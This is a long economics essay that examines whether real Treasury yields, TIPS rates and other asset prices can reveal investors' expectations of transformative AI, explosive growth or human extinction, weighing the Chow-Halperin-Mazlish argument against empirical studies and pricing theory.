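where *p* is the probability that the bond's payment becomes worthless to its holder before it arrives, whether through extinction or through abundance. (TIPS also pay interest along the way, so strictly the formula fits them only if the yearly hazard is constant.)

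In August 2025 the 30-year real yield was 2.6%. If it would have been 1.5% without AI, the gap is 1.1 points, which adds up to 0.33 over 30 years and gives an implied probability *p* of 28%. If it would have been 2.5%, the gap is 0.1 points and *p* is 3%. In November 2026 the yield was 3.19%, and the same two baselines give 40% and 19%.

Nobody observes *r*₀. The best anyone can do is borrow a figure from some period or model in which AI played no part, and there are several candidates:

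| Assumed 30-year yield without AI | Basis | *p* when the yield was 2.6% (August 2025) | *p* when the yield was 3.19% (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | Average for 2015–2019 | 40% | 50% |
| 1.6% | End of 2022 | 26% | 38% |
| 2.3% | Average of long TIPS, 2003–2007 | 9% | 23% |
| 2.8% | Chow and colleagues' model without AI | below zero | 11% |
| 4.0% | Average of long TIPS in 2000 | below zero | below zero |

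It is hard to rule any of these out. Few bond investors were probably thinking about transformative AI in 2005 or 2017, yet those years give very different baselines, and there is no particular reason to expect the right baseline for 2026 to match either. A negative probability, which Chow and colleagues' 2.8% baseline would have produced at the end of 2022, only means that the assumed baseline is too high.

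AI might also lower the baseline, because fear of survivable disasters and a less predictable future both reduce real yields. In that case, even a perfect record of yields from before anyone thought about AI would give too high an *r*₀, and the formula would understate the risk.

For a 30-year bond, an error of 0.1 percentage points in *r*₀ changes *p* by two or three percentage points when *p* is below about a third. Chow and colleagues' model missed the yield in 2022 by 1.2 points, which corresponds to a 30% probability.

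The ten-year bond gives a more reliable estimate, because an error in the yield compounds for only a third as long. At the November yield of 2.78%, a baseline (the yield without AI) of 1.5% implies a 12% chance of the event within ten years, and a baseline of 2.5% implies 3%. Even a baseline of −1%, roughly where the ten-year yield stood in early 2022, implies only 31%. A 50% chance would require a baseline of about −4.2%, far lower than anything Chow and colleagues mention. So if their theory is right, their claim about the next ten years still holds up fairly well after the rise in rates. The 30-year yield no longer supports their claim about the next 30 to 50 years, because a reader who accepts the theory can now get any probability from zero to 50% by choosing a different baseline.

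### What else has raised real rates?

Attributing any part of the rise since 2022 to AI requires knowing how much of it had other causes. Economists usually look first to monetary policy. Real rates had already risen by about two points during 2022, when the 30-year yield went from −0.4% to 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attributed that rise to high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy, and did not count it as evidence about AI.

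Something similar happened in 2026, when war with Iran pushed up energy prices and the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate in September. According to a market newsletter quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US 10-Year Treasury Yield Soars To 24-Year High*, investors now expected rates to rise by 1.25 percentage points by June 2027, including September's increase, whereas nine months earlier they had expected cuts of at least one point.

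Higher expected inflation alone should not raise the yield on TIPS, because their payments rise with prices. But Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that higher real yields accounted for most of the rise in ten-year Treasury yields between late February and late September 2026. Expected inflation probably affects real yields through the central bank. If investors expect it to fight inflation by keeping interest rates well above the inflation rate, they will want a higher real yield too.

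That can explain the next few years but not the next thirty. Short-lived changes in policy should hardly affect the forward rate for lending between year 10 and year 30:

| | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield | Implied rate, year 10 to year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 4 August 2026 | 2.40% | 2.96% | 3.2% |
| 23 November 2026 | 2.78% | 3.19% | 3.4% |

The last column is approximate because it treats each bond as a single payment. Between August and November 2026 the ten-year yield rose by nearly 0.4 percentage points and the distant rate by less than 0.2, which is about what we would expect if investors were mainly revising their view of the Federal Reserve. Since 2022, however, the distant rate has risen by more than the ten-year yield. Investors now require a higher return to lend in the 2040s and 2050s, long after the present dispute about inflation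 will be over.

Expectations of AI in those decades would produce that pattern, but so would worries about government debt, which are unrelated to growth or extinction. A government that borrows more may have to offer a higher yield to find enough people willing to lend for 30 years. Lenders may also want a larger term premium because they are less sure about inflation, or about what the government will do when its debts come due. Xinhua's *UK 30-year government bond yield hits highest level since 1998* (2026) describes both concerns and reports that yields were rising in the United States, Germany and Japan as well as Britain.

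In August 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the Treasury would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds and borrow more through short-term bills. This was a small test of how much the supply of bonds affects yields. Enna reports that the 30-year real yield briefly fell by about 0.09 percentage points. With a fixed baseline, the formula would convert that into a fall of two or three percentage points in the probability of transformative AI, although the announcement had nothing to do with AI.

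Market turmoil can distort the yields in the other direction. At the November auction of ten-year TIPS, the gap between ordinary and inflation-protected yields implied average inflation of 2.15% over the decade, although prices had risen by 3.8% in the year to October. *US-Anleihen* quotes Enna as calling the 2.15% figure a highly unlikely forecast that reflected the week's turbulence. If investors expected 2.4% instead, the ordinary ten-year yield of 5.05% implies a real rate of about 2.65%, a quarter of a point below the auction yield.

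Companies are also borrowing heavily, partly because of AI. The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) lists a large supply of corporate debt among the reasons for September's sell-off, and Asianet Newsable links the growth of that debt to AI. In his Mercatus Center interview of March 2026, Halperin gave the example of a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion and said that borrowing for data centres was probably already pushing up interest rates. If so, AI has raised real yields through the investment-demand channel described earlier. This doesn't require anyone to expect 30% growth or human extinction, since a data centre can be a good investment in an economy that grows by 3%. In the formula, the effect belongs in *r*₀, which makes the baseline even harder to estimate from past rates.

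Most of these explanations come from journalists and market commentators, who offer reasons for every large move in prices and seldom test them. The explanations don't show how much each cause contributed. Still, the causes given are inflation, central banks and debt, not a coming economic transformation. According to Asianet Newsable, Barclays even thought the sell-off did not yet reflect the chance of sustained productivity growth.

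Halperin himself reads the rise in much the same way. On the morning of his interview the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, which he acknowledged was the highest in 20 or 25 years but thought was within historical norms. He attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. One could object that he and his co-authors have now found other explanations for two large increases in the rate they proposed to watch. He would presumably answer that the increases were too small, since he regards the argument as a "simple gut check" on growth of 10% or 30% a year, which ought to push rates far beyond 3%. He also applied the argument to a shorter period than the post had, saying that investors did not expect growth to accelerate in the next five or ten years, or maybe even the next twenty, though he considered an acceleration quite possible in the long run.

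## Do real rates in fact follow expected growth and the risk of death?

Halperin's "gut check" works only if real rates behave roughly as the Ramsey rule predicts. Investors have never had good reason to expect 30% growth, and nobody has a reliable record of how the risk of extinction has changed, so economists can only test the rule on ordinary growth and ordinary deaths. Recent data on growth mostly show an effect in the direction the rule predicts, but its size is uncertain, and longer histories often show no effect. There is hardly any evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates.

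### Yields and the growth that followed

In their January 2023 post, Chow and colleagues compared each year's ten-year real yield on inflation-linked government bonds with average GDP growth over the following ten years. Their data start in 1985 for the UK, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States. For the US and the UK, they also compared yields and growth over 15 and 20 years. Higher yields went with faster growth at every horizon, though they judged this by eye, without formal tests.

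Chow and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the data and used it to turn the ten-year yields of late 2022 into growth forecasts for the next decade. The American yield of 1.6% corresponded to growth of 2.6% a year, and the British yield of −0.2% to growth of 0.7%. One extra point of yield goes with roughly one extra point of growth. On that line, the American yield of 2.78% in November 2026 would correspond to growth of a little under 4% a year, which would be a boom but far short of explosive growth. Chow and colleagues themselves say that forecasting this way means taking the line "far too seriously".

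The main reason for caution is that the graph has far fewer independent observations than points. The ten-year comparison has about 80 points, but two neighbouring points from the same country share nine of their ten years of growth. The data up to 2022 contain only about ten non-overlapping decades, from four countries whose economies tend to rise and fall together. At the 20-year horizon, the US and the UK have one complete period each.

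Real yields also fell for most of these years while populations aged and retirements grew longer. Either change could have lowered yields even if growth had no effect on them. Two series that both drift downwards will look related even if they are not.

To get more data, Chow and colleagues compared ten-year bond yields with later GDP growth, neither adjusted for inflation, for 39 countries and as far back as 1954. They again found a strong positive relationship. But inflation raises both numbers, so a country with persistently high inflation will have high yields and high GDP growth by this measure even if its real economy stagnates. Chow and colleagues rightly treat this result as much weaker evidence.

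### Growth forecasts from 89 countries

Savers act on the growth they expect, which may differ from the growth that follows. For the November 2023 version of their paper, Chow and colleagues therefore used ten-year forecasts from Consensus Economics, which surveys professional forecasters. The data cover 89 countries over about thirty years. Chow and colleagues measured the ten-year real rate both as the yield on inflation-linked bonds, which they had for 14 countries, and as the yield on ordinary bonds minus the inflation that forecasters expected.

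The table shows how many percentage points the real rate rises, on average, with one extra point of expected GDP growth. All the numbers are from the November 2023 version.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of the rate and of expected growth | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 0.33 |
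| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 0.89 |

All eight estimates are positive and statistically significant. With expected consumption growth in place of GDP growth, the estimates run from 0.19 to 0.82. Chow and colleagues trust the estimates from changes, which average 0.53, more than those from levels, because they can't measure the level of the real rate precisely in every country.

That number is σ in the Ramsey rule, and it is near the bottom of the range economists use. At that end of the range, if 30% growth were certain, the real rate would be about 16%, not 31%.

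Setting σ at 0.5 instead of 1 matters much less for a long bond when the boom is uncertain. If investors see an even chance of 2% and 30% growth, the 30-year yield rises by about 2.3 percentage points with either value. The 10-year yield rises by 4.7 points when σ is 0.5 and by 6.3 points when it is 1.

Expected growth explains only 1% to 10% of the variation in the regressions that use changes, so other factors account for most of the movement in real rates. Recent American experience is consistent with this. Christensen and Rudebusch report that many estimates of the natural rate (the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed) have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and they call the rise a puzzle.

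The November 2023 version's treatment of default may also make the estimates too large. Investors can insure against a government's default by buying a credit default swap. Chow and colleagues assume that investors recover 60% of their money after a default, so a swap that costs 0.4% a year implies a default probability of about 1% a year. The expected loss is only 0.4% a year, but they subtract the whole 1% from the yield to get their risk-free rate. When a country gets into trouble, its default risk rises and forecasters tend to cut their growth forecasts. Subtracting too much then makes the real rate appear to fall along with expected growth. They report that the results remain significant, with the same sign, if they subtract only the price of the swap, which supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

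None of these regressions shows that expected growth causes higher rates. Good economic news might lead forecasters to expect more growth and investors to expect tighter monetary policy. Chow and colleagues planned to address this with announcements of new patents. Valuable inventions should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to monetary policy, so if real rates rise after a burst of these announcements, expected growth is the likely cause. The introduction to the November 2023 version lists this test among the paper's evidence, but the section on patents contains no estimates, only one sentence on the method and the words "In progress".

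The abstract of the December 2024 version, which a blog reprinted as *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), again claims that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe the June 2026 version as finding a correlation, with medium-term real rates higher when either expected or realised growth is higher.

### Why longer histories disagree

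Other economists who looked for the same link found a modest or even negative one. Andrews and Farboodi attribute the difference to these studies' use of shorter-term interest rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both.

The maturity matters because monetary policy can hide or reverse the long-run relationship in short-term rates. The measure of inflation matters because researchers typically estimate expected inflation with a statistical forecast based on past inflation, which can be well off. Chow and colleagues give an example from September 2023, when US inflation over the previous year was 3.7%. A simple forecast would have predicted 3.7% again, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. A one-point error in the real rate is about twice the effect that Chow and colleagues estimate for an extra point of growth.

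The most troubling result for their argument comes from *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates* (Lunsford and West, 2017). The paper compares the American real rate on safe short-term debt with more than 20 other variables, mostly from 1890 to 2016, using past data to estimate expected inflation. In the long run, real rates tended to be lower when productivity grew faster. They tended to be higher when total hours worked grew faster, and they rose and fell with GDP growth after 1950 but not over the whole period. The argument depends on real rates rising with productivity growth, because rapid growth from AI would come from productivity, not from more people working longer hours.

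Short maturities probably don't explain this result. Lunsford and West compare averages over ten years, which should remove most of the temporary effects of monetary policy. They also repeat the exercise with twelve separate decades instead of 118 overlapping ones, and their estimates hardly change. Poor estimates of expected inflation are a more plausible explanation, because prices moved so sharply around the two world wars. But random errors in the real rate would only make a positive relationship harder to detect. To turn it negative, the errors would have to be correlated with productivity growth. Lunsford and West call the finding puzzling and do not try to explain it.

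James Hamilton and three co-authors reached a milder conclusion in a 2016 study. They found little support for the idea that long-run growth is the main cause of changes in the equilibrium real rate (summarised in a post on the blog Econbrowser, *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?*, 2015). Growth could still have a smaller effect, which is consistent with the small share of variation it explains in the 89-country data.

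Borio, Disyatat and colleagues (2022), in *A Long-Term View of Real Interest Rates*, used data on 19 countries going back to 1870. An earlier version, *Why so low for so long?* (2017), lists the influences they tested, including output and productivity growth, demographics, inequality and risk. They found some of the relationships that theory predicts in particular periods, especially the last 30 years, but none that held over the whole sample. The inflation-linked bonds in Chow and colleagues' data all date from 1985 or later, so their positive result may depend as much on the period they studied as on their better measure of the real rate. Nobody can separate the two explanations, because no country in their data had inflation-linked bonds for most of the last 150 years.

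Rogoff and colleagues (2024), another of the studies that Andrews and Farboodi list, follow long-maturity rates back to the fourteenth century, so short maturities can't account for their result either. The problem with very old bond yields is instead that lenders often doubted they would be repaid. Chow and colleagues point out that real rates jump during the Napoleonic Wars in one such long history, compiled by Paul Schmelzing. They suspect the jump reflects fear of default, not a rise in the safe rate.

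Some surveys of forecasters also conflict with the theory. The San Francisco Fed's *Does Slower Growth Imply Lower Interest Rates?* describes a period when private forecasters in the United States cut their expectations of long-run growth but left their long-run projections of the real short-term rate unchanged. This is only one episode in one country, but it is some evidence against a theory about what people expect, and it doesn't rely on an estimate of past inflation expectations.

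In *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, Rachel and Smith thought global growth might slow by up to one percentage point over a decade, and that the expectation of this could account for about one point of the recent fall in real rates. They attributed more of the fall to changes in the desire to save and invest, including 0.9 points from demographic change. Their account seems representative of the modern evidence. Expected growth probably matters for long-term real rates, but other things have often mattered more.

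### From half a point to 28 points

All these studies concern small differences in growth. When cleaning their survey data, Chow and colleagues dropped any case in which forecasters changed their expected growth rate by more than half a percentage point between surveys. Keeping those cases doesn't change the signs, and most of the results remain significant. But an investor who went from expecting 2% growth to expecting 30% would be revising by 28 points, 56 times that cutoff. We can't tell from these data whether a relationship estimated on such small revisions holds for one that large.

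Chow and colleagues argue that a 28-point rise in expected growth would overwhelm everything else that affects real rates. They are right if the relationship is positive and roughly proportional, since even their smallest estimate, 0.19, implies that the real rate would rise by more than five points. A milder boom would be much harder to detect in real rates. If investors expected growth of 5% instead of 2%, the real rate would rise by 1.6 points under the average estimate of 0.53, and by only 0.6 points under the estimate of 0.19. The causes of the recent rise in rates that are unrelated to AI could easily produce an increase of either size.

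The country data may also understate the effect of a worldwide acceleration. When one country expects to grow faster than the rest, its people can borrow abroad, which limits the rise in its interest rate. If the whole world expected faster growth, there would be no outside lenders to limit the rise. Borio and colleagues find an important role for the interest rates of financially dominant countries, which suggests that national rates depend heavily on conditions elsewhere.

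### Do people who expect to die sooner save less?

Chow and colleagues searched for studies of real interest rates and existential risk and found "essentially zero existing empirical evidence". They turned instead to studies of individuals. If people who expect to die sooner save less, that at least supports the idea that fear of extinction should raise interest rates by reducing saving.

Two of the studies come from Malawi. Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler (2018) used the fact that a new AIDS therapy reached different parts of the country at different times. According to Chow and colleagues, people saved more and spent more on education when the therapy raised their life expectancy. The therapy presumably also kept people well enough to work, so some of the extra saving may have come from higher earnings. Ciancio and colleagues (2020) avoided that problem by changing only people's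 beliefs. They gave accurate information to Malawians who were too pessimistic about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in crops and livestock.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) provide the clearest number in their study of Huntington's, an inherited disease that reduces life expectancy to about 60. People who learn early that they carry the gene are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. College is a form of saving because it takes time and money now in return for higher pay later, and a shorter working life makes it less worthwhile.

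Two further studies had similar results. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that Americans who are pessimistic about their own survival save a smaller share of their income, after allowing for their attitude to risk, cognitive ability and social background. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) studied a sudden fall in deaths in childbirth in Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, and found that each extra year of life expectancy increased years of education by 3%. This study comes closest to examining a change that affects a whole population, but it measured schooling rather than bond returns.

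Together these studies make it plausible that people save less when they expect less time to use their savings. They don't show how much interest rates would move, because a few thousand Malawians or carriers of a rare gene can change their saving without affecting the return available to anyone else. People might respond more strongly to a risk of extinction, since their children wouldn't live to use the savings either, or much more weakly, since a disputed forecast about AI is easier to ignore than a diagnosis.

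### Nuclear war

During the Cold War, many people feared a catastrophe that would kill nearly everyone they knew. The economist Joel Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett, separately and together, studied whether this fear affected saving. They used a 1990 survey of 431 Americans and a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s. They also compared the American private saving rate over time with opinion polls and the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* thinks the world is to disaster.

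Chow and colleagues have given two incompatible accounts of the results. In the January 2023 post, they wrote that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less. In the November 2023 version, they wrote that a higher perceived risk went with higher saving in the survey and over time, and with lower saving only in the comparison of countries. The title of Russett and Slemrod's 1993 article on the survey, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, suggests that the post was right.

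Either result could be consistent with the theory, depending on whether people expected to survive the war. The evidence is also only correlational. Countries where people feared war more in the 1980s differed from other countries in many ways that could affect saving, and anxious Americans likewise differed from relaxed ones.

Research on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 uses share prices rather than interest rates. Finer (2021) used intelligence assessments that were secret at the time to compare American companies by how exposed their headquarters were to the missiles in Cuba, and found that shares in the more exposed companies fell further. Burdekin and Siklos (2022) collected daily share prices from Canada, Mexico and the United States, and concluded that investors saw only a very small risk that the crisis would lead to nuclear war.

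Finer's result suggests that investors thought about which cities the missiles might destroy, but comparing companies can't show whether investors feared extinction. Andrews and Farboodi show that if two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices doesn't depend on the probability that money will be worthless by then, because that probability reduces both prices by the same proportion. The gap between exposed and sheltered companies would therefore have been the same whether investors put the risk of human extinction at zero or at 20%.

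Very short-term government debt would provide a more direct test. If investors in October 1962 had thought there was a 1% chance that everyone would die within a month, the theory implies that a one-month Treasury bill should have yielded about 12 percentage points more, at an annual rate. But a nuclear war between the superpowers would probably have left survivors, and investors who hoped to be among them could have bought safe assets and pushed the yield down instead.

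## If money is worthless after extinction, can any price reflect the risk?

Many people object that interest rates could perhaps forecast an AI boom but never extinction, because nobody can spend their winnings after extinction. For example, an investor who predicted in October 1962 that a nuclear war would kill everyone could not have made any money by being right.

### Why a correct prediction of doom earns nothing

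The investor Peter Thiel made this point in "The Optimistic Thought Experiment" (Hoover Institution, 2008), long before the debate about AI and interest rates. If the world ends, he wrote, even gold in a locked chest will be worthless, because there will be nothing left to buy. He argued that investors who prepare for the end miss good opportunities if it doesn't come and have nothing if it does. A fund manager might gain nothing by thinking about thermonuclear war, since neither the fund nor its manager would survive it.

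Thiel then asked whether it could make sense to pay more than expected value for a share when the alternative to success is a catastrophe. Suppose globalisation has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, and a company's shares will be worth $100 if it does. In theory a share is worth $10 today. But it is worth $100 in every world where investors survive, so perhaps any price up to $100 could make sense. The reverse trade is to sell insurance against global catastrophes. If nothing terrible happens, the insurer keeps the premium. After a very large disaster the government might rescue the insurer or cancel the policies, and after the largest one there might be nobody left to claim. The insurer may therefore never learn that it charged far too little for the worst risks.

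Critics of the 2023 forum post applied similar reasoning to bonds. Markets usually absorb what investors know because investors expect to profit by trading on it. But suppose an investor becomes convinced that AI will kill everyone in 2040. An asset that pays out in 2041 is no use to her, and nobody who shares her view would buy it from her in 2039. She does best to enjoy herself a little more and otherwise invest as if the world will go on, since her investments matter only if it does. If everyone who understands the danger behaves this way, bond prices will reflect the beliefs of people who don't understand it, and a low real rate will be no evidence that extinction is unlikely.

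The risk of extinction doesn't change what one asset is worth compared with another that pays on the same date, but it could still change other prices.

### What cancels out

Take two assets that pay *Y* and *Y*′ on the same future date. The discount factor *M* is zero in states where humanity is extinct, so those states add nothing to either price. Each price is therefore the probability that *M* is above zero, times the average of *M* × *Y* (or *M* × *Y*′) over the states that remain:

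*V*(*Y*) = P(*M* > 0) × E[*M* × *Y* | *M* > 0].

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula for *Y*′ contains the same probability, so it cancels when we divide one price by the other:

*V*(*Y*) / *V*(*Y*′) = E[*M* × *Y* | *M* > 0] / E[*M* × *Y*′ | *M* > 0].

Andrews and Farboodi have to relax a standard assumption to get this identity. Economists usually require *M* to be above zero in every state, because otherwise an investor could get a chance of a payment for nothing. But a payment after extinction is worthless, so they also allow *M* to be zero.

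Suppose a government bond and a riskier company bond each promise one dollar, after inflation, in 20 years. The table compares a world with no risk of extinction and one with a 50% chance of extinction before the bonds mature. In both columns, investors have the same beliefs about the worlds in which they survive.

| | No chance of extinction | 50% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the government bond | $0.60 | $0.30 |
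| Price of the company bond | $0.48 | $0.24 |
| Ratio of the prices | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Yield of the government bond | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Yield of the company bond | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Both prices halve and both yields rise by more than 3.5 percentage points, but the ratio of the prices stays the same and the gap between the yields hardly changes. Fear of extinction would therefore barely show up in the extra yield on corporate bonds or in breakeven inflation.

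The ratio might still move on alarming news. A report of a much more capable AI system could make investors fear extinction more and also change how much they expect a company to earn if humanity survives. Only the change in expected earnings would affect the ratio. Andrews and Farboodi use this property to rule out one explanation of how bonds behave around AI releases. The test works in only one direction, because an unchanged ratio is compatible with any change in the risk of extinction.

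The probabilities no longer cancel if the assets pay on different dates. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the next ten years and a 50% chance of surviving the next thirty. A payment due in ten years is then worth 10% less than without the risk, and one due in thirty years 50% less. The later payment loses 44% of its value relative to the earlier one, which adds about 2.9 percentage points to the forward rate between year 10 and year 30. Fear of extinction should also lower share prices more for companies whose profits lie far in the future than for others, although higher interest rates would do the same whatever their cause.

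Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggest looking at land prices and rental contracts, which can cover much longer periods than bonds. A buyer who pays more to own land outright than to lease it for a century is paying for the years after the lease ends, which are worth nothing if humanity is gone. Researchers have used rental contracts to estimate discount rates over periods of up to 1,000 years and found surprisingly low rates, certainly below 10%. But these rates include inflation and risk, and land is a poor source of forecasts because investors who think it is too expensive can't easily bet against it.

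### Spending instead of betting

The price of a bond measures how much people will give up now for a payment later. In the table, the government bond falls from 60 cents to 30 because a saver who thinks there is a 50% chance that the dollar it pays will be useless to her will give up only half as much spending to get it. If she is right, she benefits by having spent more before extinction, so the price can fall without anyone having to collect on a bet afterward.

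Chow and colleagues draw the same distinction. A bet that interest rates will rise pays only if other people change their minds in time, while someone who borrows to spend now gains even if nobody else ever agrees with her. They suggest "You can short the apocalypse" as a slogan for their post, explicitly disagreeing with Thiel.

The distinction also explains why the $100 share in the Hoover Institution essay is odd. If a catastrophe would wipe out every other investment too, then a bond that promises $100 on the same date is also worth only $10 today. An investor who has already decided to save can ignore the catastrophe when she chooses between the bond and the share. But if she pays $90 for the share, she gives up $90 of spending for a one-in-ten chance of $100, which makes sense only if she has no use for the money now. Thiel thought that a perceived lack of alternatives might lead investors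 to pay such prices, but they could spend the money instead, at least if they don't already have more than they can use.

Some readers of the forum post defended planning only for survival by comparing it to "playing to your outs" in card games. A player who will lose unless the next card is an ace should play as if it will be an ace, because otherwise nothing she does makes any difference. Likewise, once humanity is extinct, it won't matter how anyone invested. This reasoning is right for a choice between two investments that pay on the same date, where it amounts to the same thing as the price-ratio identity. But it is bad advice about how much to save. Only the final result counts in a card game, whereas life before extinction has value of its own, so it matters how people spend those years even if extinction follows.

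The argument that no price can reflect extinction risk sounds most convincing when the end might be very near. Someone who learned that the world had a 50% chance of ending tomorrow could get little from spending an extra million dollars tonight, so she might as well keep her savings in case the world survives. With twenty years' notice, she could use them to retire early, work fewer hours or travel more.

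Savers might plan only for the worlds in which they survive, even if that is bad advice. If they all did, they would save as if the extinction risk were zero, and real rates would not reflect it, however frightened people were. But studies of people who expect to die early suggest that many would save less, at least when the danger is personal.

### How much would savers have to change?

Critics also point out that no individual, however rich, can spend enough to move the world's interest rates, and that tens of millions of people would have to change their habits. Many people would have to want to spend more, but in the simplest model total spending doesn't change, because the interest rate rises until people are content with what the economy produces.

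If only some people are worried, we can work out how much they matter. Let *h*ᵢ be the extinction hazard that person *i* believes in, and let σ be 1. By the Ramsey rule, she plans for her spending to grow at the rate *r* − ρ − *h*ᵢ. Total spending has to grow at the economy's rate *g*, so

*r* = ρ + *g* + *h*ₐ,

where *h*ₐ is the average of everyone's *h*ᵢ, weighted by how much each person spends. If people who do 1% of the spending believe in a hazard of 5% a year, and nobody else sees any danger, the real rate rises by 0.05 percentage points. To raise it by a full point, they would have to do 20% of the spending. Chow and colleagues likewise describe asset prices as roughly an average across investors, weighted by wealth. On this account the interest rate is more like a poll in which rich people have more votes than a verdict by whoever knows most about AI. Well-informed investors could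 have more influence than this if they made large bets, but that depends on how much they can borrow and whether the bets are worth making.

The worried minority also loses influence over time because they spend more of their wealth early. Their share of total spending shrinks by nearly 5% a year for as long as the world survives, and halves in about 14 years. Long-term rates would therefore reflect their fear even less than short-term rates do. The Hoover Institution essay describes a similar effect among investors who predict financial doom, who have been wrong for so long that they have little money left to invest. Markets normally become more accurate because people with bad forecasts lose money to people with good ones. But for as long as the world survives, people who ignore the risk of extinction end up with more of the money, whether or not they were right to ignore it.

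Individual savers have little to gain from getting the risk right. Suppose a woman has $1 million to last her 40 years, earns no interest and is not impatient. With no danger of extinction, she spends $25,000 a year. Now she learns that there is a 20% chance that everyone will die ten years from now. With σ at 1, her best plan is to spend about $29,400 a year for the first ten years and $23,500 a year after that if she is still alive. Switching to this plan benefits her only as much as an extra $125 a year would under the old one. Many people would not bother to switch for so little, but if nobody did, bonds that mature after the danger would cost 25% more than they were worth to savers.

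The gain from changing her plan grows much faster than the risk. If the chance of extinction is 50%, she should spend $40,000 a year at first and $20,000 later, and the change is worth about $1,400 a year. So interest rates could fairly easily fail to reflect a moderate risk of extinction, but that would be less likely if most savers put the chance at about 50%.

The saver also has nobody to estimate the risk of extinction for her. One commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted an appendix about share prices, thought that this lack of professional help made interest rates less trustworthy than share prices. Professional investors are rewarded for telling good shares from bad ones, but nobody pays them to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide whether to spend their savings instead. The commenter claimed no expertise,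 but the problem seems real, because a fund manager who persuaded her clients to withdraw their money and spend it would put herself out of work.

### People who save for someone else

People who save for their heirs still have reason to consider extinction risk, because their heirs would die too. The same is true of a charity that plans to build hospitals in 2060.

Donors who want to prevent extinction have an even stronger reason to spend early, since their money is useful only before extinction. Chow and colleagues call this "impatient philanthropy", by analogy with an argument of the economist Philip Trammell. Trammell argues that donors who care about the future as much as the present should be willing to save for a long time, because their money earns interest and will do more good later. Chow and colleagues point out that donors who expect transformative AI soon should discount the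 future by more than the market does, which reverses the conclusion for them. They recommend only that philanthropists who disagree with the market about AI stop using the market's interest rate for planning.

Other savers would respond weakly or not at all. Workers often can't withdraw from a pension before a certain age. Very rich people may already buy everything they want, so expecting a shorter future wouldn't make them spend more. People who fear losing their jobs to AI, but not extinction, have a reason to save more. For these reasons, a low real rate is weaker evidence that people feel safe.

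### Can a believer profit before the end?

An investor could also try to profit while money is still useful. Chow and colleagues suggest selling long-term government bonds short, which means borrowing bonds, selling them and hoping to buy them back at a lower price. They mention that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written publicly about making such a bet. They estimate that if real rates rose by three percentage points, one fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose 60% of its value. That figure is somewhat high, because each further rise in the yield lowers the price by less than the one before. A loss of about 45% is more realistic, and it would still earn the short seller a large profit.

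Critics reply that an asset that pays only after extinction will be worthless on the last day, so nobody who knows that will buy it the day before, or on any earlier day. That is true of such an asset, but a short sale of bonds can pay off before extinction. The seller profits as soon as bond prices fall, and they will fall as soon as enough savers would rather spend their money than lend it.

She depends entirely on those other savers. Someone who bets that a company will go bankrupt collects when it does, even if everyone else was confident in the company until that morning. But someone who bets on extinction can't collect when it happens, so she is betting on whether other people will come to share her fear, and how long before extinction they will.

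If the risk of extinction is steady, a bet on rising interest rates may have plenty of time to pay off. With an extinction hazard of 2% a year, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving the next ten years, so an investor would probably live to spend the gains if other investors came to share their view within a decade. Suppose a bet against long bonds costs 1% of the position per year, because long bonds usually earn a little more than cash, and gains 45% if rates rise by three points. Over ten years the costs add up to about 10%, so the bet roughly breaks even if the chance of that rise is one in five. This ignores the risk of having to close the bet early after losses.

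People who expect the world to end within a few years have less reason to bet on rising interest rates. One commenter on the post by Chow and colleagues doubted that many people would be tempted by a large fortune with three years of normal life left to spend it. The commenter also worried that belief in a near end might stop spreading once everyone open to the idea had accepted it. Investors who expected this would stay out of the trade, and so would anyone counting on them to push rates up.

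Chow and colleagues think that anyone who refuses to bet because the market may never have a chance to correct must believe both that AI will take over more or less overnight and that markets are bad at anticipating such things. This seems too strong, because markets might correct only in the last year or two, or rates might fall first. If warning signs made people fear a severe disaster that they would survive, they would rush to buy safe bonds, and anyone shorting those bonds would lose money just as others began to take the danger seriously.

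### Is growth any easier to price?

Someone who correctly bets on moderately fast growth can enjoy the winnings, which is why many people think markets can forecast growth but not catastrophe. The difference shrinks as growth becomes more extreme, though, because winnings are worth less to people who are already rich. The table shows how much a dollar won in the future is worth, compared with a dollar today, to someone whose spending has kept pace with the economy. It assumes σ is 1 and leaves out impatience.

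| | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 82 cents | 67 cents |
| 5% growth | 61 cents | 37 cents |
| 30% growth | 5 cents | 0.25 cents |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |

After two decades of explosive growth, a successful bet is almost as useless as it would be after extinction. If σ is 0.5, the values in the 30% row rise to 22 cents and 5 cents, which is still low. In the model that Andrews and Farboodi use, extreme abundance and extinction have the same effect on prices.

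If someone dismisses low real rates as evidence about extinction because the winnings from betting on it would be worthless, they should therefore be nearly as sceptical of low rates as evidence about explosive growth over the same period.

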